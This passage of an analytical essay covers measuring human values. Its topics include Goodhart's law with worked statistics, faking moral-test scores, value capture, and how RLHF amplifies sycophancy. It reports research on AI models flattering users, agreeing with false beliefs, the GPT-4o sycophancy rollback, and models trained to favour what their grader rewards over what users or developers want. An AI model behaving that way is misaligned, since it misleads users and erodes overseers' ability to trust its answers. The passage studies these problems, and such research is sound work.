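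|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pull on impulse | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Some pull | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Strong pull | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Very strong pull | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| No pull, but interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

A company that sees users view ten posts per visit cannot tell whether they gain 10 from each visit or nothing. If it keeps increasing *p* to lengthen visits, the net benefit eventually falls below zero. The reflective side then decides not to open the app, so the most engaged users suddenly quit.

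A post that is hard to resist may also be more enjoyable, so impulsive appeal is not always bad. In the example with *q* at 0.8, if *v* rises by 0.8 times *p*, the net benefit rises from 5 to 6 as *p* increases to 0.5, then falls as *p* increases further.

The model explains how people could spend hours on something they would be better off without. Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stopped using social media were no less happy, and some were happier. But they assume rather than show that reflective preferences are the real ones, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Someone who thinks an hour of silly videos is worth something, even if the viewer later disapproves of it, would calculate the benefit differently.

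In the model, some acts are also better evidence than others. The reflective side always decides whether to open the app, so a visit shows that the user expects to benefit from it, while staying for another post may show only that the last one was hard to resist. Real people often open apps out of habit too, but a decision someone has time to consider is still likely to be better evidence of their values than one made in half a second.

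### Which to believe

How much weight conduct deserves depends partly on what the researcher wants to know. A canteen manager deciding how much beef to order should look at what Anna eats. A politician who wants to know whether she would support a ban on factory farming should ask her, because she may be willing to give up cheap beef if everyone else has to, but not on her own. Her meals cannot show this, because when she chooses what to eat, she is not choosing for everyone else.

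Conduct is most convincing as evidence of values when people know what they are choosing, have time to think, can afford the alternative and gain nothing by impressing anyone. It is much weaker evidence when they are poor, misinformed or acting on impulse. What people say is most useful where conduct doesn't meet these conditions, or where they rarely face the choice in real life, as long as they have little reason to flatter themselves.

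Sometimes a conflict between what people say and what they do is more informative than either alone. If a woman says that she wants to spend less time on Twitter but spends more each month, a researcher who looks only at her answer will miss how strong the temptation is, and one who looks only at her screen time will conclude that she likes Twitter more and more. It would help to know whether she would pay for an app that blocks it. Because paying is a costly act, a revealed-preference theorist would accept it as evidence, and it would support what she said over what she did. If she refused to pay, she might be insincere, or she might doubt that the app would work.

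## Why choosing the highest-rated option favours errors

Scores based on what people say or what they do reflect their values imperfectly. Such scores can still be good enough to describe what people think on average. Using them to pick the best option is riskier, because an option can score highest by being good or by being overrated, and one that outscores hundreds of others is usually both to some degree.

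### From a joke about money to four mechanisms

The economist Charles Goodhart noticed a problem of this kind in monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began trying to control inflation by setting targets for the amount of money in the economy. There are several ways to measure that amount, and each country tended to choose the measure that had the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975, many of these relationships had broken down. Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that countries had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that any pattern in past data tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

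Goodhart meant his law as a throwaway line, with no theory behind it, but other people took it seriously. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its best-known wording in *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper on audits of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that can make a measure fail in this way. Scott Garrabrant first proposed them in 2017.

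The *regressional* type of Goodhart's law occurs because anyone who selects for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. Suppose a hospital asks its staff to rate the fairness of 1,000 rules for allocating donated organs. The highest-rated rule is probably fairer than most, but luck, such as generous raters or an appealing description, probably also raised its score.

In the *extremal* type, the search for a high score leads to cases unlike any that people used to check the score. Suppose people rate how responsibly self-driving cars behave, and give higher ratings to cars that leave pedestrians more room. A developer who fits a straight line to these ratings and builds the car with the highest predicted score will end up with one that never leaves the garage, because that keeps it farthest from pedestrians. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional type to estimating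 within the range of one's data, and the extremal type to extrapolating beyond it.

The *causal* type occurs when someone raises the score without advancing the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answers that are long because they are informative. If a model of human ratings learns to reward length, selecting for its scores produces longer answers that are no better. Likewise, careful moral advice may tend to be long, but padding careless advice doesn't make it careful. An ethics course that coached students on the nine statements of the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale would also raise their scores even if their concern for strangers stayed the same.

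In the *adversarial* type, other people with their own aims respond to the measure. If a company hires whoever scores highest on an honesty questionnaire, dishonest applicants have the most to gain by lying on it. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart’s Law and Machine Learning*, model people who can distort what a prediction model measures about them, at some cost to themselves. Suppose each point on a question adds *w* to an applicant's overall score, and exaggerating by *x* points costs the applicant *cx*²/2 in effort or risk. The applicant's net gain is:

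***wx* − *cx*²/2**

This is largest when *x* = *w*/*c*, which raises the overall score by *w*²/*c*. Doubling the weight on a question therefore quadruples the distortion. With costs of this kind, the company would do better to spread the weight across several questions. If four questions are equally hard to fake, giving each a weight of 1/4 produces a quarter of the distortion of giving one a weight of 1.

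*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that "adversarial" is too broad a category and that the regressional type doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is fair. In Goodhart's case, the relationship broke down after central banks began to rely on it, whereas staff ratings of organ rules can be just as accurate after the hospital chooses one as before. But Manheim and Garrabrant call the regressional type the most fundamental, because no inexact measure can avoid it. It is also the easiest type to calculate.

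### How much of a high rating is error

Let *U* be an option's rating, *V* its true value and *e* the error in the rating:

***U* = *V* + *e***

Suppose *V* and *e* are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Someone who sees only the rating wants to know how good the option is likely to be. Because *V* and *e* have the same distribution, nothing in the problem changes if they swap places, so for any given rating they must have the same expected value. Those two expected values add up to *U*, so each of them is half of it:

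**expected *V* given *U* = *U*/2**

If the variances differ, the expected value is *U* multiplied by the ratio of the variance of *V* to the variance of *U*. This ratio is the reliability of the ratings, which is 0.5 in the example.

Suppose someone picks the highest-rated of 1,000 options. The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The ratings have a variance of 2, and so a standard deviation of 1.41, so the chosen option's expected rating is 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. Its expected value is half its expected rating, or about 2.3.

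| Number of options | Expected rating of the winner | Expected value of the winner | Expected value of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

Choosing by rating still helps a great deal. A randomly picked option has an expected value of 0, while picking the highest-rated of 1,000 gives about 70% of the improvement that picking by true value would give. The winner's expected value is, however, below its rating of 4.6. Considering more options also helps, although each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.

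*Photons = Tokens* (2026) gives a more general version. If the correlation between ratings and values is *ρ*, a share *ρ*² of the winner's apparent advantage is real and the rest is error. For large numbers of options, *N*, the apparent advantage grows roughly in proportion to √(2 ln *N*). Even for 1,000 options, this formula overestimates the advantage, giving 3.7 standard deviations instead of 3.2. The paper calls the error "pure gaming", which is misleading because the same amount would occur even if everyone involved were honest.

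*Embedded Agency* suggests that the regressional type is the easiest to beat, by using Bayes' rule to work out the expected value from the rating. In the example, that means halving every rating, which gives a more realistic forecast but doesn't change which option wins. The correction matters more when some ratings are less accurate than others. Suppose one organ rule is rated 4 by a handful of people, with an error variance of 3, and another is rated 2 by a large sample, with an error variance of 0.25. The first has an expected value of 4 × 1/4, or 1, and the second 2 × 1/1.25, or 1.6, so the hospital should choose the second.

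### When very large errors are common

The reassuring result depends on very large errors being extremely rare, as they are in a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, analyse other error distributions. They call Goodhart's law *weak* when optimising the measure further is useless for the goal, and *strong* when it is harmful. They show that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

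Suppose the options' true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so an option picked at random has an expected value of 0.5. Each rating is the true value plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The table shows the expected value of an option with a given rating, for three error distributions.

| Rating | Normal errors | Exponential errors | Power-law errors |
|---|---|---|---|
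| 2 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.53 |

If values lie between 0 and 1, an option can get a rating of 10 only through an error of between 9 and 10. If errors are normal, an error of 10 is more than a million billion times rarer than an error of 9, so the error was almost certainly close to 9 and the option's value is close to 1. If errors are exponential, an error of 10 is only about seven times rarer than an error of 9, and an error of 5 is rarer than an error of 4 by the same factor. A rating of 10 is then no better as evidence of value than a rating of 5, which is the weak form of Goodhart's law.

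In the power-law column, the frequency of an error is proportional to its size raised to the power −3.5. An error of 10 is then only about 1.4 times rarer than an error of 9, so a rating of 10 is hardly evidence that an option is good. The expected value is highest, at about 0.83, for options rated about 1.3. Anyone who insists on a higher rating will get a worse option on average, which is the strong law.

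The distribution of the options' values matters too. If a few options are far better than the rest, and such options are more common than equally large rating errors, an extreme rating is good evidence of an extreme value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that ratings then remain an excellent guide even among the highest-rated options.

They also offer a rough rule for how selective it is safe to be. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, they suggest going no further than the top 49% of options. To select the top 1% safely, they would want a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are for errors with thick tails and would be far too cautious for normally distributed errors. In the earlier example, choosing the top 0.1% was clearly worthwhile with a correlation of only 0.71. The rule can be too strict even with thick tails. In one of their examples, where the values follow a power law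 as well as the errors, the harm begins only at around the top one in four million.

On a rating scale from 0 to 6, no error can be larger than 6 points, so errors can't follow a true power law. But dollar awards and the scores that most RLHF systems use have no such limit. To limit the damage from errors in these scores, developers often penalise a system for moving too far from its original behaviour. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this penalty may not be enough. Relaxing the penalty can make the system as useful as one likes if the errors have thin tails, but if the tails are thick, the system can achieve extremely high scores while being no more useful than before training.

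### When bad options attract the largest errors

The results so far assume that an option's error has nothing to do with its value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption and distinguish four outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens as the required rating rises |
|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Ratings stay informative and the expected value approaches its maximum |
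| Benign | Ratings become uninformative among the remaining options, but the expected value still approaches its maximum |
| Weak | The expected value stays below its maximum |
| Strong | The expected value falls to its minimum |

The definition of "strong" is stricter than in the 2024 paper. The power-law column above would count only as weak, because the expected value falls back to 0.5, the value of a random choice, rather than to 0. The example with 1,000 normally distributed options is benign. Among very highly rated options, small differences in rating show little about which is better, but raising the minimum rating still improves the average value.

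If values and errors are both normal, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the outcome stays benign even when they are correlated, as long as values vary more than errors do. Things can go much worse when the errors have thick tails. In their main example, values follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1, so many options are nearly worthless and a few are very good. Errors tend to be larger for options with less value. In one version, the chance that an option with value *v* has an error greater than *x* is:

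***e*^(−*v*(*x* − 1))**, for *x* of at least 1

Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. An option with a value of 2 has about a two-in-a-billion chance of an error above 11, while one with a value of 0.1 has a 37% chance. So almost every option with an extreme rating has a value close to 0. Options rated above 100 have an average value of about 0.01, and this average falls towards 0 as the cutoff rises.

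Thinner tails make this example worse, whereas they help when errors are independent of values. In the version just described, the chance of an error above *x* across all options is 1/*x*. If it is 1/*x*² instead, large errors are rarer but even more concentrated among the worst options, and the average value of options rated above 100 drops to about 0.0001.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already constructed an even worse case. At every level of value, the errors average zero and have the same variance, so the ratings would pass the usual checks for bias. But the errors have thicker tails for worse options, and selecting higher and higher ratings leads to worse and worse options, without limit.

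Both examples are artificial and show only that such outcomes are possible, but something milder could easily happen with moral ratings. People seeking approval for a bad policy need flattering wording more than people promoting a good one, so bad policies may well get the most misleading descriptions.

### Why more raters do not expose the winner

A framing effect persists however many people rate the options, so wording can decide which option wins. Suppose a health agency invites 1,000 proposals, lets each sponsor write the description, and funds the proposal the public rates highest. If people react to the wording as they did in the disease problem, proposals described in terms of survivors will beat equally good ones described in terms of deaths, and adding raters will make that result more certain.

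Suppose one person's rating has an error variance of 10, of which 1 comes from wording that affects everyone in the same way. By the formula for shared error, the average of 10,000 ratings still has an error variance of about 1. If the proposals' true values also have a variance of 1, and everything is normally distributed, this is the same problem as before. The winner has an expected rating of 4.6 but an expected value of 2.3. Recruiting a million more raters would not narrow this gap.

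If the agency repeats the survey in the same words with new raters, the winner will again score about 4.6, which looks like confirmation. If it rewrites the description so that the new wording's effect on ratings is unrelated to the old wording's, the expected score is 2.3.

A sponsor could also write 1,000 descriptions of a single proposal and submit the one with the highest rating. They all describe the same proposal, so the sponsor is selecting purely for error in the ratings. With the same error variance of 1, the winning rating would be too high by about 3.2 on average.

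### How much optimisation is too much

Researchers disagree about how often the strong law applies. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that it plausibly applies by default when developers optimise general-purpose AI systems very hard, because the gap between what developers want and what a system optimises is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. They add that nobody can tell in advance where optimisation will start to do harm, and conclude that it should be limited.

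The theorems show which combinations of value and error lead to harm but not how common those combinations are, so they don't establish that the strong law is the default. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) more cautiously notes that these mechanisms don't make every proxy harmful and that a proxy needs testing under the kind of selection it will face. The point about not knowing where the harm begins is harder to dismiss, because rare, very large errors will usually be missing from the data people use to check a measure. A thick tail of errors can therefore look like a thin one until someone selects hard enough to expose it.

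*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows formally that, in its model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of detail about what people want. But an agent with suitably limited capabilities can use an imperfect proxy to improve on the present situation. This fits the power-law example, where ratings were a good sign when moderately high but not when extreme.

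### Whether there is a true value to miss

All of these calculations compare a rating with a true value, *V*. The AI safety researcher Charlie Steiner objects that people have no such *V* inside them. To work out what someone values, an observer has to decide which circumstances to consider, what to do when the person's answers conflict, and how to extend those answers to unfamiliar situations. Different decisions lead to different values, and Steiner thinks no one set of decisions is uniquely correct. If so, it makes no sense to say that an organ rule with a rating of 4.6 is really worth 2.3 to the hospital's staff. Steiner also considers the usual version of Goodhart's law unhelpful for building an AI that learns human values, because it implies that every method will fail to find a *V* that doesn't exist.

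The evidence on constructed preferences gives some support to this objection. If someone's opinion about flipping the switch depends on whether they read "save" or "kill", they may have no underlying opinion that either answer could misrepresent.

One reply is that Goodhart's law works here as an impossibility argument, and such an argument is stronger if it starts from the other side's assumptions. Suppose an engineer says it is safe to maximise a score because the score correlates with what people value. A critic can grant that people have perfectly definite values and still show that maximising the score may go badly. The engineer's task is no easier if people's values are less definite.

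The reply supports the warning but not the arithmetic. The critic needs only one counterexample to show that a correlation does not guarantee a good outcome, and can invent whatever *V* is convenient. But the figure of 2.3 describes a particular *V*, so it is meaningless if there isn't one. Steiner answered that the main target was the naive assumption of a single correct standard, and that the hard part is explaining how an AI system can go wrong without one.

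Some failures can be identified even when people have no settled view of what a proposal is worth. Suppose a health agency finds that a proposal wins under one description and loses under another, and that most of its supporters withdraw their support once they have read both. The agency can conclude that the proposal won because of its wording.

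## Human ratings as test scores and training targets

Decades before anyone trained a language model on ratings, psychologists tested whether people could deliberately raise their scores on the Defining Issues Test, a test of moral reasoning. James Rest based it on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning advances through fixed stages, from fear of punishment, through respect for law and convention, to principles that could govern a whole society.

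### Answering a moral test as someone else

People who take the test read six dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and rank a list of considerations by importance. The more weight they give to principled considerations, the higher they score. High scorers also tend to be politically liberal. *Individual Moral Judgment and Cultural Ideologies* (Narvaez, Getz and colleagues, 1999) cites 37 statistically significant associations of this kind, most of them correlations of 0.40 to 0.60.

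In 1983, the psychologist Nicholas Emler and his colleagues Renwick and Malone tested whether the scores simply reflect politics. They had students take the test as themselves and again as a political radical or a conservative would. Moderate and right-wing students scored higher when they answered as a radical. The researchers concluded that moral reasoning and political attitudes are "by and large one and the same thing".

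According to Kohlberg's theory, this should not happen, because people cannot recognise the arguments of a stage they have not reached. They could therefore fake a low score but not a high one. A 1975 experiment by McGeorge had supported the theory. Bernardi, Bean and Massey (2004) report in *The influence of political ideology on DIT scores* that people who tried to look bad in that experiment lowered their scores, while people who tried to look good did not raise theirs. Hau likewise found in *Moral Development and the Ability to Fake in a Moral Judgment Test* that Chinese junior high school students could not fake a high score.

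But a conservative who tries to look good will presumably give answers that conservatives admire, so these experiments don't rule out Emler's explanation. The accounting researchers Fisher and Sweeney tested it more directly. Bernardi and colleagues report that 112 students took the test normally, then took it again two weeks later as someone "extremely liberal" or "extremely conservative". Scores rose when students answered as a liberal and fell when they answered as a conservative, and a repeat with 137 students had much the same result.

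In a third experiment, with 221 students, Fisher and Sweeney asked one group to pick out the statements meant to represent the highest level of moral judgement. Under the normal instructions, liberals had scored clearly higher than everyone else. Under the new instructions, conservatives did better than usual and liberals perhaps slightly worse, which left no difference between them. Apparently many conservatives could recognise the principled statements but normally ranked them low because they disagreed with them.

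However, Bean, Bernardi and Massey (2001), in *DIT scores and political ideology*, found no significant change when 98 accounting students answered as a liberal or a conservative. They later attributed Fisher and Sweeney's results to the seven-point scale used to classify students' politics, which counted only the middle answer as moderate. This explanation is unconvincing because the scale only determines which group a student is in, and Fisher and Sweeney had found a change in how the same students answered. Bean, Bernardi and Massey could also easily have missed a real effect, because their sample of 98 was divided by political outlook and by role.

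In a more general defence of the test, *What does the DIT measure?*, Thoma, Barnett and colleagues (1999) accept that researchers can change scores by changing how people approach the test, but deny that this is direct evidence about its validity. They are right that a test can work under normal instructions even if people can distort their scores under others. But if conservatives can raise their scores by pretending to be liberals, a low score is poor evidence that someone is *incapable* of principled reasoning, which is what a low score means in Kohlberg's theory.

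Defenders also argue that the test measures something politics leaves out. Narvaez and colleagues studied 96 members of two churches, one liberal and one conservative. Test scores, religious beliefs and political identity together predicted opinions on issues such as abortion and free speech very well, with a multiple correlation of 0.79. However, the study measured political identity with a single question that had five answers. A second rough measure of politics would also have improved the prediction, so the result does not rule out Emler's view.

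Emler later came closer to the defenders' view. After four more studies, Emler, Palmer-Canton and St James (1998) concluded that a preference for conventional reasoning depends on political identity, but that principled reasoning may be unrelated to it. In one of the studies, with 51 participants, scores correlated highly with political attitudes when the researchers had drawn attention to people's political identity, but not when they had drawn attention to personal identity.

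Researchers who only want to compare large groups under normal conditions may be able to accept these problems. The problems would matter much more if a university used the test to select students, because a conservative applicant could get a higher score by answering as a liberal would, without reasoning any better.

### When people adopt the score as their goal

An applicant who fakes an answer still knows what they think, but the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a deeper change, which he calls *value capture*. Someone whose values are rich, subtle or still developing enters a setting, such as a workplace or a social network, that offers a simplified version of those values, usually a number. Eventually the simplified version replaces the original values in their thinking. For example, someone might buy a fitness tracker to become healthier and end up caring mainly about their step count.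 Someone who joins Twitter to argue against injustice might come to judge their posts by how many likes they get.

Value capture can make a bad measure look valid. Suppose a charity ranks its staff by how many people they reach, and most of them at first think this misses the point of their work. If they gradually adopt the number as their goal, the ranking will match what they say they value in a later survey. A researcher could take this as evidence that the charity chose a good measure, when the staff's values had changed to fit it.

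Adopting a number as a goal can help people. Someone who vaguely intends to exercise may walk more, and be better off, because they care about their step count. Nguyen worries that institutions choose measures that are easy to collect and compare across many people, so a measure is unlikely to suit any one person's life. He uses examples and philosophical argument to explain how people can lose sight of what they valued, but he doesn't estimate how often they do.

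### From paired ratings to a trained model

AI developers turn ratings into a target deliberately. In its standard form, RLHF has three steps:

1. People read two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one.
2. Developers use these choices to train a *reward model*, which gives every response a score.
3. Developers adjust the language model to produce high-scoring responses more often, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

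The second step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which connects scores to choices:

**chance that people prefer A to B = 1/(1 + *e*^(score of B − score of A))**

If people prefer A 55% of the time, A's score should be higher by the natural logarithm of 0.55/0.45, or about 0.20. In the ideal case, the third step multiplies the original probability of each response by:

***e*^(*β* × score)**

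and then rescales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1. The number *β* represents how strongly developers optimise for the score. A weaker penalty for changing the model's behaviour means a larger *β*.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use these equations to explain *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Here is a simple case with invented numbers. A user states a false belief, and the original model agrees with it 30% of the time. Whenever raters compare an agreeing response with a correcting one, they choose the agreeing one 55% of the time. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by (0.55/0.45)^*β*:

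| Strength of optimisation (*β*) | Chance that the model agrees with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 20 | 96% |

Raters who are almost indifferent between agreement and correction can therefore produce a model that nearly always agrees.

### When optimisation increases agreement

In real data, some agreeing responses score well and others badly. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreement increases if and only if the average of *e*^(*β* × score), where *β* is the strength of optimisation, is higher among the original model's agreeing responses than among its correcting ones. When optimisation is weak, agreement usually increases if agreeing responses have the higher average score.

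With strong optimisation, a few extreme scores can matter more than the average. Suppose every correcting response scores 1, while 90% of agreeing responses score 0 and the other 10% score 4. Agreeing responses then average 0.4, and with a *β* of 0.25, the rate of agreement falls from 30% to 28%. With a *β* of 1, it rises to 50%, because training favours the few agreeing responses that score 4. A developer who tried only the weaker setting would wrongly conclude that the ratings discourage sycophancy.

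The strength of raters' preferences also matters. Suppose they choose agreement over correction 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs of responses, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the correction is superb. Raters then choose agreement 54% of the time overall, yet its average score under the Bradley–Terry model is lower than correction's, because the one strong preference for correction outweighs the nine weak preferences for agreement.

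Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters might favour agreement because it can seem kinder or because they may share the user's mistake. If the second reason is important, models should become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also rate the responses. The researchers did not test this conjecture.

They did test how existing reward models score agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and the corrections scored higher on the rest.

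To see what optimisation would do, the researchers had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more responses made the result more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher, and less sycophantic on the others. The method almost guarantees this, because the researchers used the same reward model to sort the prompts and to choose the responses, though they sorted the prompts using responses from a different model. They also found that a model was more sycophantic after RLHF than before it.

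They propose subtracting a penalty from the score of any response that agrees with a false belief, and derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. In the simple example it is 0.20, which cancels the raters' preference and leaves the model agreeing 30% of the time, as it did originally. They prove that this penalty changes the result of ordinary RLHF as little as possible, but they did not train a model with it. Papadatos and Freedman had earlier found that a similar penalty reduces sycophancy when a reward model picks the best of several responses.

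To apply the penalty, developers need to detect agreement reliably, which is difficult when a response supports the user only through what it emphasises or leaves out. Training against a flawed detector could also teach a model to agree in ways the detector misses.

### How much raters favour agreement

Even a slight preference for agreement is enough for the mechanism to work, but the preference must exist in cases where the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for such a preference in three large sets of human ratings. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each response agreed with it. In a sample of 299 responses, the model's judgements of whether a response agreed inappropriately matched those of the majority of human judges 92% of the time.

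The table shows how often raters preferred the more agreeable response minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points. The "moral" rows also include claims about personal relationships.

| Users' claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 10.6 | 8.6 | 1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | 14.5 | 14.2 | 4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | 14.7 | 19.6 | 3.3 |
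| Invalid moral claims | 3.4 | 23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the evidence weakens the simple explanation that raters like flattery and so teach it to models. Part of the preference for agreement is a preference for correct answers, since a good response to a valid claim should usually agree with it. But a weak preference in the ratings could still have a strong effect after training. In Chatbot Arena, raters who chose between responses that differed in agreeableness picked the more agreeable one 59% of the time, compared with 55% in the example above. The study didn't involve training models on these ratings, so it can't show how much the preference would grow.

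The result for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena is the most worrying. Its raters are members of the public who vote on responses to their own prompts, so the result fits the conjecture that people reward agreement more when they wrote the prompt. In Community Alignment, which collects ratings from five countries to study differences in values, raters slightly preferred responses that agreed less with such claims. The datasets differ in many other ways, including the kinds of question people asked, so we can't tell from this comparison why the results differ.

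When a language model does the rating instead of people, the wording of its criteria matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to favour agreement, such as empathy and supportiveness, and had another model write criteria for each. The criteria for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

The researchers then trained a small model on each set of criteria and, separately, on criteria that favoured the opposite value. After ten training steps, the models trained to promote the 20 values agreed inappropriately only 0.3 percentage points more often than those trained to promote the opposites. After 1,000 steps the gap was 3 points (39.9% against 36.9%), and it was in the same direction for every value. For 20 values picked at random, the direction of the gap varied. Criteria that sound admirable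 can therefore encourage sycophancy, though the effect in this experiment was modest even for values the researchers had chosen to produce it.

### The GPT-4o update and other signs of pleasing the grader

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. The company reported that the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

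OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses. Because the update changed several things at once, the company's own diagnosis can't isolate the effect of the ratings.

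According to the account, OpenAI released the update because its standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results. The user trial was a poor check on the thumbs data, because people who enjoy flattery are likely to favour it in both.

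Sycophancy also depends on what a model is told about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written for a particular fictional user and designed to draw inappropriate agreement. Placing a one-paragraph profile of that user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. A profile of someone else made little difference. The rate rose in every model, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. Without profiles, the models agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement and 14% from those who seemed open to it. A test that uses only anonymous, open-minded users would therefore underestimate the problem.

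A model can also learn to do what its grader favours, and the grader may not be the user. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run. The researchers taught each version that its grader favoured one thing and that its users or developers favoured another. Later versions more often did what the grader favoured. Because the versions came from the same run, the training probably caused the change. But the run included no safety training, so the result may not apply to the models that companies release.

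If this tendency is common, better ratings would solve only part of the problem. Developers hope that rewarding honest answers will produce a model that answers honestly in general, but it might produce one that does so only where it predicts that the grader will reward honesty.

### Agreement in moral advice

Most of this evidence concerns factual mistakes or general approval. Researchers can look up the right answer when a user gets a date wrong, but they need some other standard for moral claims. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, a language model labelled some moral claims "invalid", and those labels were themselves moral judgements. The penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose has the same problem, since a developer using it for moral advice would have to decide which moral beliefs are false.

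One way round this is to describe the same conflict from each person's side and check whether the model's verdict depends on who is asking. Myra Cheng and colleagues did this in *ELEPHANT*, using disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In 48% of cases, the models they tested cleared both the person at fault and the person wronged. This does not prove flattery in every case, because a model could consistently apply a standard under which neither person was to blame. But it would be odd for such a standard to clear both sides so often in disputes where readers had blamed one of them.

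In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026), Cheng and colleagues also studied how such advice affects people. In one experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI model. Those who talked to a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its responses as better and trusted it more.

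Some participants may have been in the right, and not every relationship is worth repairing. But a model that always takes the user's side cannot distinguish these cases from others, and the people it misleads have little reason to give it a lower rating. Developers collect ratings like theirs for RLHF, so training on them would probably make moral advice more flattering, though the experiment did not include that step.

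## What can be recovered from inconsistent answers

Answers that change with the wording, or from one week to the next, can still contain information about what people value. Researchers can extract it in several ways, but each relies on assumptions that the answers alone cannot confirm.

### People whom the wording does not sway

In the disease problem, 72% of people chose the certain programme when they read about lives saved, and 22% when they read about deaths. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show what can be learned from such percentages even if each person answers only once. They make four assumptions:

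1. The wording does not affect which option a person really prefers.
2. The people who see each wording are alike, as they will be on average if researchers assign the wordings at random.
3. Anyone who would choose the same option under both wordings prefers that option.
4. The wording only ever pushes people one way. Here, nobody would choose the certain programme when reading about deaths but reject it when reading about lives saved.

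If the fourth assumption holds, the 22% who chose the certain programme despite reading about deaths would have chosen it under either wording. Likewise, the 28% who gambled despite reading about lives saved would always gamble. Half of the people are therefore consistent, and 22/50, or 44%, of those prefer the certain programme. In general, if *p*₁ is the higher percentage and *p*₂ the lower:

**share who are consistent = *p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)**

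**share of consistent people who prefer the option = *p*₂/(*p*₂ + 1 − *p*₁)**

We can't tell from these figures what the other half prefer. The overall share of people who really prefer the certain programme could be anywhere from 22%, if none of that half do, to 72%, if all of them do.

Averaging the answers to the two wordings can mislead. Suppose 90% of voters support a proposal under one wording and 60% under the other. The average is 75%, but 86% of consistent voters support it. The voters who follow the wording pull the average towards 50%, which could defeat a proposal that needs 80% to pass. If those voters have no real preference, the consistent voters' preferences may be the only ones that can be recovered.

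If inconsistent people do have preferences, researchers need to know how they differ from consistent people. Someone with a strong opinion is presumably harder to sway, and strong opinions may be more common on one side. Goldin and Reck looked for such a difference at an American insurance company that changed its pension plan in 1998. 49.1% of new employees joined when they had to sign up, and 85.9% did when the company enrolled them unless they opted out. By the formulas above, 63.2% of employees were consistent, and 77.7% of those wanted to join. The share of all employees who wanted to join could be anywhere from 49.1% to 85.9%.

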